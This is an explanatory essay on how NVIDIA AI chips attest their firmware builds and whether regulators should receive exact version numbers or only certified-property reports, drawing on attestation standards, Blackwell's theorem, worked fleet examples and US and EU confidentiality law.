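# Hiding Exact Firmware Versions from Regulators of AI Chips

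## What an AI chip reports about its firmware

AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs), are the processors on which companies train and run large AI models. Each chip depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls it. A chipmaker compiles many versions of this firmware over a product's life, and each compiled version is called a build. Some recent chips can prove to a remote computer which build they are running by sending an attestation, a statement about the chip's identity and state that the chip signs with a secret key.

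A government that regulated AI chips, through means such as export licences or a treaty, could demand attestations from the chips. It could ask for an exact report, which gives the firmware's version numbers or cryptographic fingerprints, or accept a property report, which gives only an assurance that the firmware has some certified property, without identifying the build. Withholding the exact version may protect the chipmaker's secrets, chips that still lack a security patch, and details of how a data centre is set up. It also makes it harder for the regulator to notice unusual firmware, investigate incidents and check whether the certification was sound.

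Such a scheme has five roles. The chipmaker designs the chip and writes its firmware. The operator, often a cloud provider, owns or runs the chips. The verifier is the service that compares a chip's report with known values and issues a result. The certifier decides which builds have a given property, and the regulator receives the result and acts on it. One organisation can fill several roles. For example, NVIDIA writes the firmware for its GPUs, publishes the values that a correct build should produce, and runs a verification service.

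NVIDIA built its system for customers who rent "confidential computing" machines. Before sending secret data to such a machine, a customer wants evidence that the cloud provider cannot read what is inside. A regulator would use the same system to check somewhat different things.

### One attestation, step by step

Before any chip is switched on, NVIDIA generates a reference integrity manifest as part of each driver build and each vBIOS build, according to the *Introduction* to its manifest service. The vBIOS is start-up firmware stored in flash memory on the GPU. The driver is software on the host computer that lets the operating system use the GPU, and it comes with more firmware. A manifest is a signed file of reference values, which are the measurements that a known build should produce. A measurement is a hash, a short string computed from code or settings that changes if even one bit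 of the input changes.

A wiki page from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the Internet's technical standards, explains the contents of one such manifest, for an NVIDIA network card. The manifest holds five measurements, four of which are 512-bit hashes. None of them describes what the firmware does, so a reader can use them to recognise a build and for very little else.

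The practice of measuring firmware at start-up comes from ordinary computers. *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (Sadeghi and Stüble, 2004) describes how a small trusted component hashes the first code to run and writes the hash into a protected register. That code can then hash the next piece and record the result, and so on up to the operating system. NVIDIA lists the measured components of its GPUs as the hardware configuration, the vBIOS, the hardware's state at initialisation, certain settings during operation, and the small programs that the driver loads onto the chip.

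The rest is an exchange of messages. A developer set it out in a thread on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, roughly as follows:

1. The party asking for the attestation generates a nonce, a random number for use once only, and sends it to the GPU's driver.
2. The driver passes the request to a processor on the GPU, which returns signed measurements.
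3. The verifier obtains the GPU's certificate, follows the chain of certificates above it, and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
4. The verifier checks the signature on the measurements against the certificate.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the reference values in the manifests for that driver and that vBIOS.

Without the nonce, an operator could record one good report, load different firmware, and keep presenting the recording for years. The nonce is a number that nobody knew beforehand, and the signed report must contain it, so an old report fails.

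The developer in the same thread had loaded a modified version of the driver's kernel module (the part that runs inside the operating system), and the check still passed. The reply explained that the GPU signs measurements of the vBIOS, the chip's fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. A driver version in an attestation is therefore good evidence about the firmware on the chip but weak evidence about the host computer. Assurance about the host requires a separate attestation from the CPU side.

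NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* documents two options for the verifier, a local program that does the comparison on the user's own machine and a connection to NVIDIA's remote service. According to Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, the remote service accepts the GPU's evidence, fetches the manifests, validates the signatures, makes the comparison, and returns a signed result in a standard format, the Entity Attestation Token. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service adds that the remote verifier runs in an attested enclave, so it can offer proof of its own state.

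The verifier looks up the manifest it needs by name, and the name contains the version. For drivers, NVIDIA's *API Documentation* defines the name as a fixed prefix, then the product, then the driver version. For example, the command in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* for fetching a manifest by hand uses the name "NV_GPU_DRIVER_GH100_535.104.05". A verifier of this design therefore cannot do its check without learning the version.

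### The result that NVIDIA's verifier issues

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in the result. NVIDIA introduced the current edition, version 3.0, with a new interface in April 2025, according to its *Releases* (2025). This edition separates checks that earlier editions combined. The result contains an overall token, which holds a single true-or-false verdict on the whole attestation, the nonce and the issuer, and a token for each device, which holds the detail.

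The detail includes the exact driver and vBIOS versions as plain text; NVIDIA's examples are 550.90.07 and 96.00.9F.00.01. Sample output in NVIDIA's *Command Reference* likewise shows a driver version, 575.32, beside a line confirming secure boot. The detail also includes some two dozen other fields, such as whether the nonce matched, whether the measurements matched, whether each certificate was valid, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was enabled, the hardware model, and a unique device identifier. With this exact report, a regulator could look up the build, read the security bulletins about it, and compare it with last month's build.

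Several of these fields already resemble a property report. "Debugging disabled" is true of many builds, so it doesn't reveal which one a chip is running. The overall verdict compresses everything into one bit, and the overall token holds a digest of the device tokens rather than their contents. An operator could in principle hand over only the overall token, but it would make a poor property report because it has no field that identifies the chip or states what "true" is supposed to guarantee.

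The meaning of a "true" verdict can also change while the chip stays the same. Until December 2024, NVIDIA's service passed GPUs running pre-release drivers, whose manifest certificates carry a "hold" status. Since then it has passed them only when the client opts in. A GPU with a pre-release driver could therefore pass in November and fail in December with identical firmware and measurements. A reader can work out why from the version string, but to interpret the verdict alone, they need to know which rules the verifier was applying that day.

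### The 2026 draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

A newer format leaves out the version string. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a joint attestation result for machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud that combine an Intel CPU with NVIDIA GPUs. Its six authors work at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF and that lapses after six months unless renewed. It is an individual submission, and in May 2026 it was not in any of the streams through which the IETF publishes standards.

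The May version from Kostal and colleagues was due to expire on 22 November 2026, but a revision dated 19 July has replaced it and expires on 20 January 2027. The GPU fields are the same in both. They include a status, an optional set of coarse grades for things such as configuration and executables, the results of the signature and nonce checks, and lists of the measured parts of the GPU that did and did not match the reference values. The draft copies only the maker and the hardware model directly from the GPU's own evidence.

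A result can still reveal the version if it includes either of two optional items, the identifiers of the manifests that the verifier used or the raw evidence, which is everything the GPU signed. Under NVIDIA's naming rule, a driver manifest's identifier reveals the driver version. For vBIOS manifests, the rule lists only a board number, a product code and a board ID, with no field labelled "version". But one real identifier ends in 96005E0001, which is very probably the version, because adding dots gives 96.00.5E.00.01, exactly the form of the vBIOS versions in NVIDIA's claims. The draft does not require verifiers to use NVIDIA's names, however, and its sample token has only the placeholders "ID-Driver" and "ID-Vbios" in those positions. A verifier could therefore follow the draft whether it disclosed the build or concealed it.

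Under the same draft, the result reveals much more about the CPU. It includes hashes of Intel's security module and of the software that started the virtual machine, along with security version numbers, which are counters that a vendor raises when it fixes a security flaw. It also lists the Intel advisories that explain a poor rating. In the sample token, the CPU platform is rated "OutOfDate", with two advisories listed, although the CPU's overall status is favourable. The values are only examples, but the format allows a favourable status to appear alongside a missing patch.

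Security version numbers and advisory names fall between an exact report and a property report. They disclose which known flaws remain open without necessarily identifying one build. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026) leans towards full disclosure. It proposes a token containing digests that commit to each attached device's own evidence, which is sent separately in its original form. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* describes the opposite extreme, a preview feature that reports an NVIDIA GPU's confidential-computing state as either ON or OFF. Google warns that the claim covers only the GPU driver, not the whole device.

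### Properties in place of builds

The idea of attesting to a property dates from 2004, when two research groups published versions of it during the debate over "trusted computing" in personal computers. PC makers were starting to install a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, that could sign hashes of all the software a machine had started. Critics feared that online services would use those hashes to decide whose software people could run.

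Sadeghi and Stüble also worried that a film distributor, say, could not examine every operating system at every patch level, so it would approve a few mainstream configurations and shut out Linux. They further objected that an exact report gives whoever receives or intercepts it a complete description of the machine, which makes an attack easier to prepare, and that data locked to one exact configuration becomes unreadable after a routine update. They proposed attesting only to properties, which machines with entirely different software can share. They defined a property as an aspect of a platform's behaviour with respect to some requirement, such as strict separation between processes.

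Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM's Zurich laboratory made a similar proposal in *Property Attestation* (2004). They called the existing method "binary attestation" because it identifies the binary files a machine runs, and complained that it needlessly discloses the machine's complete configuration. Their examples of properties include the absence of certain vulnerabilities and the ability to enforce certain policies.

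Both groups ran into the same difficulty. A chip can hash its firmware, but it cannot work out from the hash, or in practice from the firmware itself, what the firmware will do. Sadeghi and Stüble thought that automatic derivation of properties was difficult if not impossible with the methods of the time, and put their long-term hope in software that comes with a mathematical proof of its own behaviour. Until then somebody has to examine each build and vouch for it. In their scheme a trusted third party signs a property certificate, which links one configuration *S* to one property *P*. A property report is then valid if there is some build *S* for which two things hold:

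- the chip has signed *S* as the firmware it is running now;
- the certifier has signed the pair (*S*, *P*).

The regulator learns *P* and that such an *S* exists, but not which one. Everything the regulator knows about the firmware's behaviour comes from the certifier's signature, because the chip's signature contributes only a hash. If the certifier examined the build carelessly, the report is just as well formed and convincing. For this reason, Sadeghi and Stüble listed accountability among their requirements, meaning that everyone has to trust the third party but its misbehaviour should be detectable. They also noted that a newly published bug can undermine a property after it has been certified, so certificates need revocation or short lives.

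Poritz and colleagues let the certifier be a manufacturer certifying its own products, an independent evaluation laboratory, or a company approving the software on its own machines. They also observe that a verifier may trust a software distributor to identify which files belong to which product but not to certify that the product is secure, a distinction that suits AI chips well.

The case for attesting to properties rather than exact configurations was stronger for home computers than it is for AI chips in at least one respect. Poritz and colleagues argued that nobody could keep track of every acceptable configuration of every PC, but they conceded that exact attestation is practical where machines have few and stable configurations, as on a company network. A data centre full of one maker's GPUs looks more like a company network than like the world's PCs. The concern about secrecy still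 applies to AI chips, but the worry about discrimination applies only in part, since a regulator may have good reason to reject particular builds. Sadeghi and Stüble also assumed that, in nearly all practical cases, the party asking for an attestation has no real interest in the exact configuration. That assumption is much easier to accept for a film distributor than for a regulator.

### The same chip, two reports

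The table shows what a regulator might receive from one NVIDIA GPU at one moment. The version strings are sample values from NVIDIA's documentation. The property and its certifier are invented for illustration.

| Item | Exact report | Property report |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Unique device identifier | The same identifier |
| Freshness | Nonce matches | Nonce matches |
| Driver version | 550.90.07 | Absent |
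| vBIOS version | 96.00.9F.00.01 | Absent |
| Measurements against reference values | Match | Absent; the verifier made the comparison beforehand |
| Secure boot | On | Absent, unless the property covers it |
| Debugging | Disabled | Covered by the property |
| Property | None; the regulator infers it from the build | "Runs only signed code, with debugging disabled" |
| Who judged the firmware | The regulator, or experts it chooses | The certifier |

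A second GPU running a different approved build would produce a different left-hand column, but its right-hand column would differ only in the identifier and nonce. How much the property report conceals therefore depends on how many builds the certifier has approved. If twenty builds have the property, the regulator cannot tell which one is running, but if only one does and the regulator knows this, the report reveals the build. Poritz and colleagues similarly noted that a machine attesting to a property under a policy that trusts only one software vendor reveals that all its software comes from that vendor. Sadeghi and Stüble wanted to allow the list of approved configurations to be kept secret, so that nobody could devise properties to exclude a particular configuration.

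### Three audiences for a version number

In proposals, "hide the firmware version" can mean hiding it from the public, the verifier or the regulator. The consequences differ, and a scheme can hide the version from any one of them without hiding it from the others.

The version numbers themselves are public. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* is an open web page that lists supported combinations of GPU, vBIOS and driver, and in April 2025 a simple query to the manifest service returned a list of its identifiers, including versions. The public doesn't know which chips, in whose data centre, run which version today, and an attacker with a working exploit for one version would want that information. Keeping it from the public does not require a property report, because a regulator can receive exact reports in confidence, as tax authorities receive accounts. An objection to exact reports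 therefore needs a further reason, such as a fear that the regulator will leak or misuse the information.

Hiding the firmware version from the verifier is much harder. NVIDIA's remote service receives the GPU's signed measurements, and its privacy notice discloses that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity. Together, these could let NVIDIA link a firmware build to a location, a link that outsiders lack. Using another firm's verifier may not keep the measurements from NVIDIA. Intel's Trust Authority service forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA, embeds NVIDIA's answer in its own, and issues no token if NVIDIA's service is down. A local verifier keeps the measurements on site, but unless it has stored copies of NVIDIA's manifests, it still has to request them from NVIDIA under names that contain the version. Sadeghi and Stüble sketched cryptographic proofs that would conceal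 the configuration from everyone who checks it, but in NVIDIA's documented process the verifier receives the measurements and compares them.

The remaining audience is the regulator, the one that matters for a property report in the sense used here. Poritz and colleagues described a "verification proxy" that fits this case. It stands between the machine and the party that wants assurance, receives the exact measurements, looks up the certificates and passes on only the properties. The operator has to trust the proxy to keep the configuration confidential, and the regulator has to trust it to report honestly. If the regulator ran the proxy itself, it would see every build. So unless it uses the cryptographic proofs, a property report always requires another party that knows the exact version and that the regulator trusts.

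## What a regulator can no longer learn from a property report

In effect, the certifier behind a property report defines a function *f* that takes a build and returns an answer. An exact report gives the regulator the build *b*, while a property report gives it only *f*(*b*). If four different builds all have the property, *f* returns "pass" for all four, so the regulator cannot tell from the report which one the chip is running. In practice, *f* is a lookup in a list of approved reference values, as in *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting to the properties of large AI models.

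*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) uses a standard economic model of an observer's information, a partition that sorts all possible states of the world into groups. The observer learns which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is the true one. Merging groups produces a "coarsening", which gives the observer the same information or less in every state. The observer knows a claim is true only if it is true in every state in the group. A report of "pass" groups all certified builds together, so the regulator knows that a passing chip is free of a particular flaw only if every certified build is free of it. If one certified build has the flaw, the regulator cannot rule out the flaw in any passing chip, however few of them run that build.

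### Blackwell's theorem

Less detail never helps a regulator that is the only decision-maker, receives the information free of charge, and uses it sensibly. For such a regulator, any report computed from the exact report cannot be worth more than the exact report itself.

A regulator that receives *b* can do anything it could have done with *f*(*b*), because it can compute *f*(*b*) itself and ignore the rest. It needs the certifier's list to compute *f*(*b*), but the list can accompany either kind of report. A regulator that receives only "pass" cannot calculate the build from it.

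To put this in symbols, let *p*(*b*) be the probability that a chip runs build *b*, and let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the average benefit to the regulator of taking action *a* towards a chip that runs *b*. The two reports are then worth:

- V(exact) = Σ over all *b* of *p*(*b*) × max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *b*)
- V(property) = Σ over all answers *y* of max over *a* of [ Σ over the *b* with *f*(*b*) = *y* of *p*(*b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) ]

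In the first line, the regulator picks the best action for each build. In the second, it picks one action for each answer and must use it for every build with that answer. Using one action for several builds cannot do better than using the best action for each, so V(exact) ≥ V(property).

The general result covers reports with random noise as well as reports that merge cases. David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) compared two sources of evidence by the results a statistician could achieve with each. It proved that if randomising the output of one source can imitate a second, then anything achievable with the second is achievable with the first. It proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) reported that Sherman and Stein had since proved both directions for experiments with finitely many outcomes,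 and it removed that restriction. In the modern statement given in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one source is a noisy version of another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and losses, finds the other at least as good.

Nobody can reconstruct the exact report from the property report, so by the theorem's converse there must be some decision for which the exact report is strictly better. The theorem doesn't establish whether any regulator will ever face that decision.

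### The same-action test

The two formulas differ only in that an exact report lets the regulator treat builds differently when they share an answer. The regulator therefore loses nothing by getting a property report instead if, for each possible answer, the same action is best for every build that shares it. We call this condition the same-action test. If a property report fails the test, the loss is the benefit forgone on each chip that gets the wrong action, summed over the fleet.

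Suppose a regulator can only renew or suspend a licence, and renewal is the best choice for any chip with certified firmware. A report that the firmware is certified is then enough for the regulator to choose correctly. Now suppose the regulator can also order an update or send an inspector. The best action may be an update for a chip running a two-year-old certified build, and an inspection for a chip in a commercial data centre running a certified build not meant for use there. The regulator can't distinguish these cases from the property report. A property report can therefore become inadequate when a legislature gives the regulator more powers, even if the chips haven't changed.

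Other evidence can narrow the gap between the two reports but cannot reverse their ranking. If an inspector has already established which build a group of chips runs, the exact report adds nothing for those chips. Blackwell proved that if one source is better than another in his sense, it stays better when the observer adds the same independent evidence to both. If one report is computed from the other, the ranking holds even when the extra evidence isn't independent, because a regulator with the fuller report can still calculate the poorer one and make the same decisions.

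### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the report costs nothing, that one party makes the decision, and that receiving the report doesn't affect what is being decided. A regulatory scheme breaks each assumption to some extent. A regulator's file of exact reports could leak to an attacker, who makes decisions too. Somebody has to pay to store, guard and read the file. Chipmakers and operators may also refuse to join a scheme that demands exact reports, or lobby against it until it lapses.

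Refusal can easily outweigh the value of the detail. Suppose that operators would enrol 10,000 chips under property reports but only 6,000 under exact reports. If the chips are otherwise alike, an exact report must then be worth more than 1.67 times as much per chip for the exact scheme to come out ahead. (The numbers are invented, and the chips that stay away are probably the ones a regulator would most like to see, which makes the comparison worse for the exact scheme.)

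The regulator's choice then comes down to one inequality. It should demand exact reports when

V(exact) − V(property) > the extra cost of exact reports,

where the cost includes leaks, storage and lost participation. The left side is never negative, so every real benefit of hiding the build has to appear on the right. This helps to sort the arguments. "The regulator does not need to know the version" is a claim that the left side is small, and even if it is true it supplies no reason to hide anything. "A leak would help attackers" is a claim about the right side.

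When information has a price, the best amount to buy may be less than all of it. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* models a consumer who buys information about a product's quality at a cost that rises with the square of the quantity, and who stops buying when the next unit costs more than it is worth. In this model, the value of information at first grows only with the square of its accuracy, so a small amount is worth almost nothing. A compromise that discloses only a little to a regulator may therefore not change any of the regulator's decisions.

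### A fleet of 10,000 chips

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips running four firmware builds, W, X, Y and Z, and the certifier has approved all four. Assume the approvals were correct, since wrong certifications raise separate problems.

| Build | Chips | Share *p* | −*p* log₂ *p* (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 7,000 | 0.70 | 0.360 |
| X | 2,900 | 0.29 | 0.518 |
| Y | 88 | 0.0088 | 0.060 |
| Z | 12 | 0.0012 | 0.012 |
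| Total | 10,000 | 1 | 0.950 |

The property report reads "10,000 pass", which is useful because it rules out uncertified firmware. But the regulator can't tell from it which of the four certified builds any chip is running, since all four would pass.

The last column gives the information missing from the property report, measured as entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A regulator that knew what share of chips ran each build, but not which chips ran it, would learn an average of about 0.95 bits per chip from an exact report and nothing from the property report. The exact report would also show that 12 of the 10,000 chips run a build that no other chip in the fleet runs.

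The average is a poor guide to what matters, however. For example, one partial report on the fleet merges Y and Z into a single group of 100 and keeps W and X apart. It carries 0.944 bits per chip, over 99% of the total, but hides the group of 12. Another partial report merges W and X and keeps Y and Z apart. It carries only 0.086 bits per chip but shows the group of 12. According to QuantEcon, a report that is better in Blackwell's sense always scores at least as high in bits, but a report with a higher score is not necessarily better in that sense. Neither of these two reports can be computed from the other, so the theorem doesn't rank them, and which one is better depends on the decision it is used for.

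Suppose a regulator is deciding which chips to inspect. Each inspection costs 1 unit, and finding a real problem is worth 50. The regulator believes that a chip on build Z has a 1 in 10 chance of a problem, and any other chip a 1 in 10,000 chance. With exact reports, it inspects the 12 chips on build Z and expects to gain 12 × (0.1 × 50 − 1) = 48 units. With the property report, it can't tell which chips those are. The average chance of a problem is about 1 in 4,500, so an inspection is expected to return about 0.01 units, less than it costs, and the regulator inspects nothing. If it inspected 12 chips at random, it would have a 1.4% chance of including at least one on build Z.

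All of that gain depends on assuming that chips on the rare build are more likely to have a problem. If build Z is a routine trial of next month's update, and the regulator knows such trials are normal, the best action is to leave all 10,000 chips alone, and the property report passes the same-action test. The exact report shows that the 12 chips run a different build, but not that anything is wrong with them.

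### Pseudonymous labels and fleet totals

A regulator and an operator might settle on something between the two reports. One option is a pseudonymous label. The verifier replaces each build's name with an arbitrary tag, so the regulator sees 7,000 chips marked "A", 2,900 marked "B", 88 marked "C" and 12 marked "D", and can tell which chips match without knowing what they are running. Another option is a fleet total, which gives the number of chips running each build, with or without the builds' names, but doesn't identify which chips they are.

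| Report | Which chips form the group of 12? | Does a bulletin about build Z concern this fleet? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes, each chip | Yes, and it shows which chips |
| Pseudonymous labels | Yes, each chip | Unknown |
| Totals with names | Only that there are 12 | Yes, 12 chips, but not which |
| Totals without names | Only that there are 12 | Unknown |
| Property | No sign of the group | Unknown |

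Labels would support the inspection decision as well as exact reports do, with the same expected gain of 48 units, because that decision depends only on which chips belong to a small group. Labels don't help when the regulator needs to connect a chip to something outside the fleet, such as a security bulletin. Named totals can be compared with a bulletin, but they don't show which chips belong to a small group. Neither labels nor named totals can be computed from the other, so the theorem does not rank this pair either.

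But a regulator that holds both sets of counts can match the label with 7,000 chips to the build with 7,000 chips, and do the same for every other label, because no two of the counts are equal. Even without official totals, a regulator that knows from sales figures or other operators that most of the industry runs build W can infer that label "A" is very probably W. The labels with 88 and 12 chips are harder to identify from rough shares, but anyone who knows that the chipmaker supplied a special build for a dozen machines can match that build to the label with 12.

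A regulator can also use dates to work out which build a label stands for. Chipmakers announce their releases, and operators tend to install them over the following days or weeks. If a new label appears on 40 chips three days after a release and on 4,000 chips a month later, it almost certainly stands for that release. The order in which labels appear reveals more, since newer builds usually replace older ones.

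A badly made label can itself reveal the firmware version. If the label is a plain hash of the version number, anybody can hash every published version number and see which result matches. Imamura (2026) notes in *Attestable Audit* that a hash conceals its input only if the input is unpredictable enough to resist guessing. Hashing the whole firmware image doesn't solve the problem where the chipmaker publishes reference values, as NVIDIA does, because anybody can then use the hash to identify the build. The label has to depend on a secret, such as a random assignment that only the verifier keeps.

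The verifier could also change the labels every month, but the chips would keep their identifiers. If the same 12 chips share one label in April and another in May, the regulator can see that they are the same group. Changing the identifiers too would prevent this, but the regulator could then no longer follow a chip from one month to the next, which many rules would require. Reporting dates only to the nearest month makes them harder to match with release dates, though it also hides a sudden change on one weekend. Labels can keep a build's name out of routine paperwork and away from casual readers, but they are weak protection against a regulator, or a thief with the regulator's files, who sets out to work out the name.

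### Questions known in advance and questions that arise later

If the regulator knows its questions beforehand, it can have the certifier design the property to answer them. For example, if it wants to know whether debugging is disabled and whether the firmware contains the fix for a certain flaw, the certifier can check each build for both, and the report can include both answers. Such a report passes the same-action test for any decision that depends only on those two points. Imamura discusses a related scheme in which developers choose which audit results to present. Because a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones, Imamura recommends that the party relying on the results prescribe the audits it requires.

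Every extra question reduces secrecy. Liang gives an example with four equally likely states, in which one observer knows only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and another knows only whether it is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. Each is left with two possibilities, but together they can identify the state. Two yes-or-no properties can likewise single out one build among four, and ten could in principle distinguish 1,024. A regulator that asked about everything to protect itself would end up learning the exact build.

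The regulator has a harder problem when it needs to know something that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose that all 10,000 chips pass in April, and in May a researcher finds a serious flaw in build Y, which ran on 88 of them. Until the certifier responds, the regulator can't tell which chips ran build Y, so it has to treat every passing chip alike. Ordering an update for the whole fleet makes sense only if fixing one flawed chip is worth more than about 114 times the cost of one update, because it would take 10,000 updates to fix 88 chips. With exact reports, the regulator could order updates for only those 88.

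The certifier can fix this for the chips now in use by withdrawing its approval of build Y. The verifier then applies the new list, and any chip still running Y fails its next check. The regulator learns which chips failed and, because the bulletin names the flawed build, can usually guess why. The property report therefore reveals the build's identity when that information is most useful to both an attacker and the regulator.

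Withdrawing a flawed build does not reveal which chips ran it in the past, because an attestation describes a chip only at the time of the check. If 60 of the 88 chips that ran the build in April have moved to a sound one by June, only 28 fail the new check. The other 60 look the same as the 9,912 chips that never had the flaw, although someone may have broken into them in April. The regulator's April records show only that they passed. Exact reports from April would identify all 88. Labels would work nearly as well, because the verifier could disclose that "C" meant build Y and leave the other three names hidden. Without exact reports, labels, or sealed records that someone opens in a dispute, the regulator cannot identify the other 60.

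Imamura's scheme may offer another way to answer questions that arise after a record is made. It runs automated audits of secret source code inside protected hardware and ties the results to a digest of the code, which a second certificate links to the digest of the running program. The verifier sees the digests and the audit results but not the code. Because the certificates apply to the code rather than to a particular session, a developer could in principle run a new audit in June, and the result would apply to every April record containing the same program's digest. The developer would need to have kept the code and be willing to cooperate, and the question would have to be one that an automated audit can settle. The prototype is also far from handling GPU firmware, since Imamura tested how it produces audit certificates on Python scripts, using a syntax check and one security scanner.

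## Trade secrets and operators' configurations

A chipmaker that offers property reports in place of exact ones will usually appeal to trade secrets. Its argument has three premises:

1. An exact version carries information that the chipmaker is entitled to keep secret.
2. A regulator that received this information would expose it or misuse it.
3. No lesser protection, such as a duty of confidentiality, would prevent the harm.

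A chipmaker has a trade-secret reason to withhold a firmware version number from a regulator only if the number reveals something and the regulator can't keep it confidential. American federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. To qualify, a version number therefore has to be unknown to rivals and useful to them.

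### What a version number gives away

An exact report contains no firmware code, and nobody can recover the firmware from its hashes. The reference values in NVIDIA's manifests are also hard to interpret. One user who compared a GPU's attestation report with the manifests found entries with generic names, such as "Measurement_1", and nothing to show which component or setting each one covered. A rival studying NVIDIA's firmware would learn more by downloading a driver package, which includes some of the firmware.

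NVIDIA's version numbers are public, so any secret must be the link between a version and something else, such as a customer, a date or a failure.

Suppose a chipmaker writes a special build for one cloud company, with a memory feature that other customers don't get. The company's exact firmware reports would list a version that isn't on any public list. A rival that saw the reports would learn that the build exists and how many chips run it, though not what it does. An unreleased build raises the same problem for a shorter time. A pre-release driver on 300 chips in June suggests a summer launch, but that information is worthless after the launch. In both cases, the chipmaker has a sound claim to secrecy, provided it also keeps the manifests out of public view. A manifest in an openly searchable service, as NVIDIA's was in April 2025, would reveal the build's name to anyone who looked.

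A series of exact reports also shows how quickly operators install fixes. The chipmaker announces most of its fixes, and the reports add when each operator installed them. If most operators skip a release for two months, a rival may guess that the release has problems. The chipmaker would rather avoid that guess, but the delay is largely a fact about its customers, so it is hard to call the delay the chipmaker's trade secret.

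A rival would probably gain the most from linking builds to failures. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in the previous section's fleet of 10,000 chips, 14 of the 7,000 chips on build W failed last month, 29 of the 2,900 on build X, and none of the others. The failure rates are 0.2% for W and 1% for X, so a competitor's sales team could tell customers that chips on build X fail five times as often as chips on build W. With property reports, a rival who had the same failure log would see only 43 failures among 10,000 approved chips, or 0.43%.

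An attestation does not record failures, so this comparison also needs fault data. NVIDIA already has such data for customers of its monitoring service, *Fleet Intelligence*. According to the release notes, the service shows each machine's kernel, firmware and driver versions and checks machines against NVIDIA's database of known vulnerabilities. It also groups GPU error codes into bursts, with an analyser that reads the vBIOS version. Operators that enrol already give NVIDIA what it needs to connect builds with faults. To do the same, a regulator would have to demand fault logs as well as exact version reports.

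### Confidentiality law

A regulator might publish version data, have it stolen, or be required to release it to someone who requests it. Theft matters most where attackers could exploit unpatched chips, and confidentiality law does little to prevent it. The law governs requests for the data, and in the United States it gives companies a good deal of protection against them.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute keeps confidential. One such statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department withholds export licence applications and related information unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that release is in the national interest (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)(1)). Reports of exact firmware versions that a company supplied as a condition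 of an export licence would probably be exempt.

A recent case tested that provision. Husch Blackwell, a law firm representing the Chinese memory maker YMTC, asked the department for the final proposals to add its client to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. WorldECR (2025), a publication on export controls, reported that in October 2025 a judge refused to rule for the department because it had not adequately justified keeping the proposals secret. The department won on 7 April 2026 after giving a fuller explanation, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), a collection of case summaries. The court also repeated its view that an agency need not pick out and release the harmless parts of a record that falls under Exemption 3. If other judges agree, a requester could not obtain the version numbers by arguing that they are harmless on their own.

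This protection used to be less certain. In *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (Rogers, 2003), an appeal court ruled on a request for export licence applications. It sided with the department even though the confidentiality clause came from an earlier Act, which Congress had passed as a temporary measure and which had lapsed. The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so a company that supplies data now doesn't face the same doubt.

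Outside export control, a company would rely on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts used to ask whether release would cause the company substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary. Harm still matters because Congress amended FOIA in 2016 to bar agencies from withholding most kinds of exempt records unless they can foresee harm from release.

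Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and the bodies that assess AI systems to protect the trade secrets they obtain, including source code. Authorities may request only data that they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. The Act covers AI systems and models, not chips, so a European scheme for firmware reports would need its own legal basis. A similar rule would still be useful in that scheme, because a chipmaker could cite it to object to a request for exact versions unless the regulator explained why it needed them.

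Misuse inside government is harder to rule out. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business secrets without authority, punishable by up to a year in prison. An official who kept the data secret but let it influence a decision about a subsidy or a purchase would be much harder to catch. A chipmaker has more reason to worry when it sells abroad, because a foreign regulator may suspect that its chips have hidden functions and may have domestic competitors to promote.

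### Tesla's software versions

American courts have already considered software versions in a dispute over car crashes. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, ordered carmakers to report crashes in which a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of impact and someone was hurt or killed or a vehicle needed a tow, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these reports, about 85% of the industry's total. That share is weak evidence about safety, because Tesla's systems have probably driven more miles than any other carmaker's.

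The regulator receives the software version, but the public copy omits it. Lambert found that Tesla redacts three items as confidential business information on virtually all of its reports: the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

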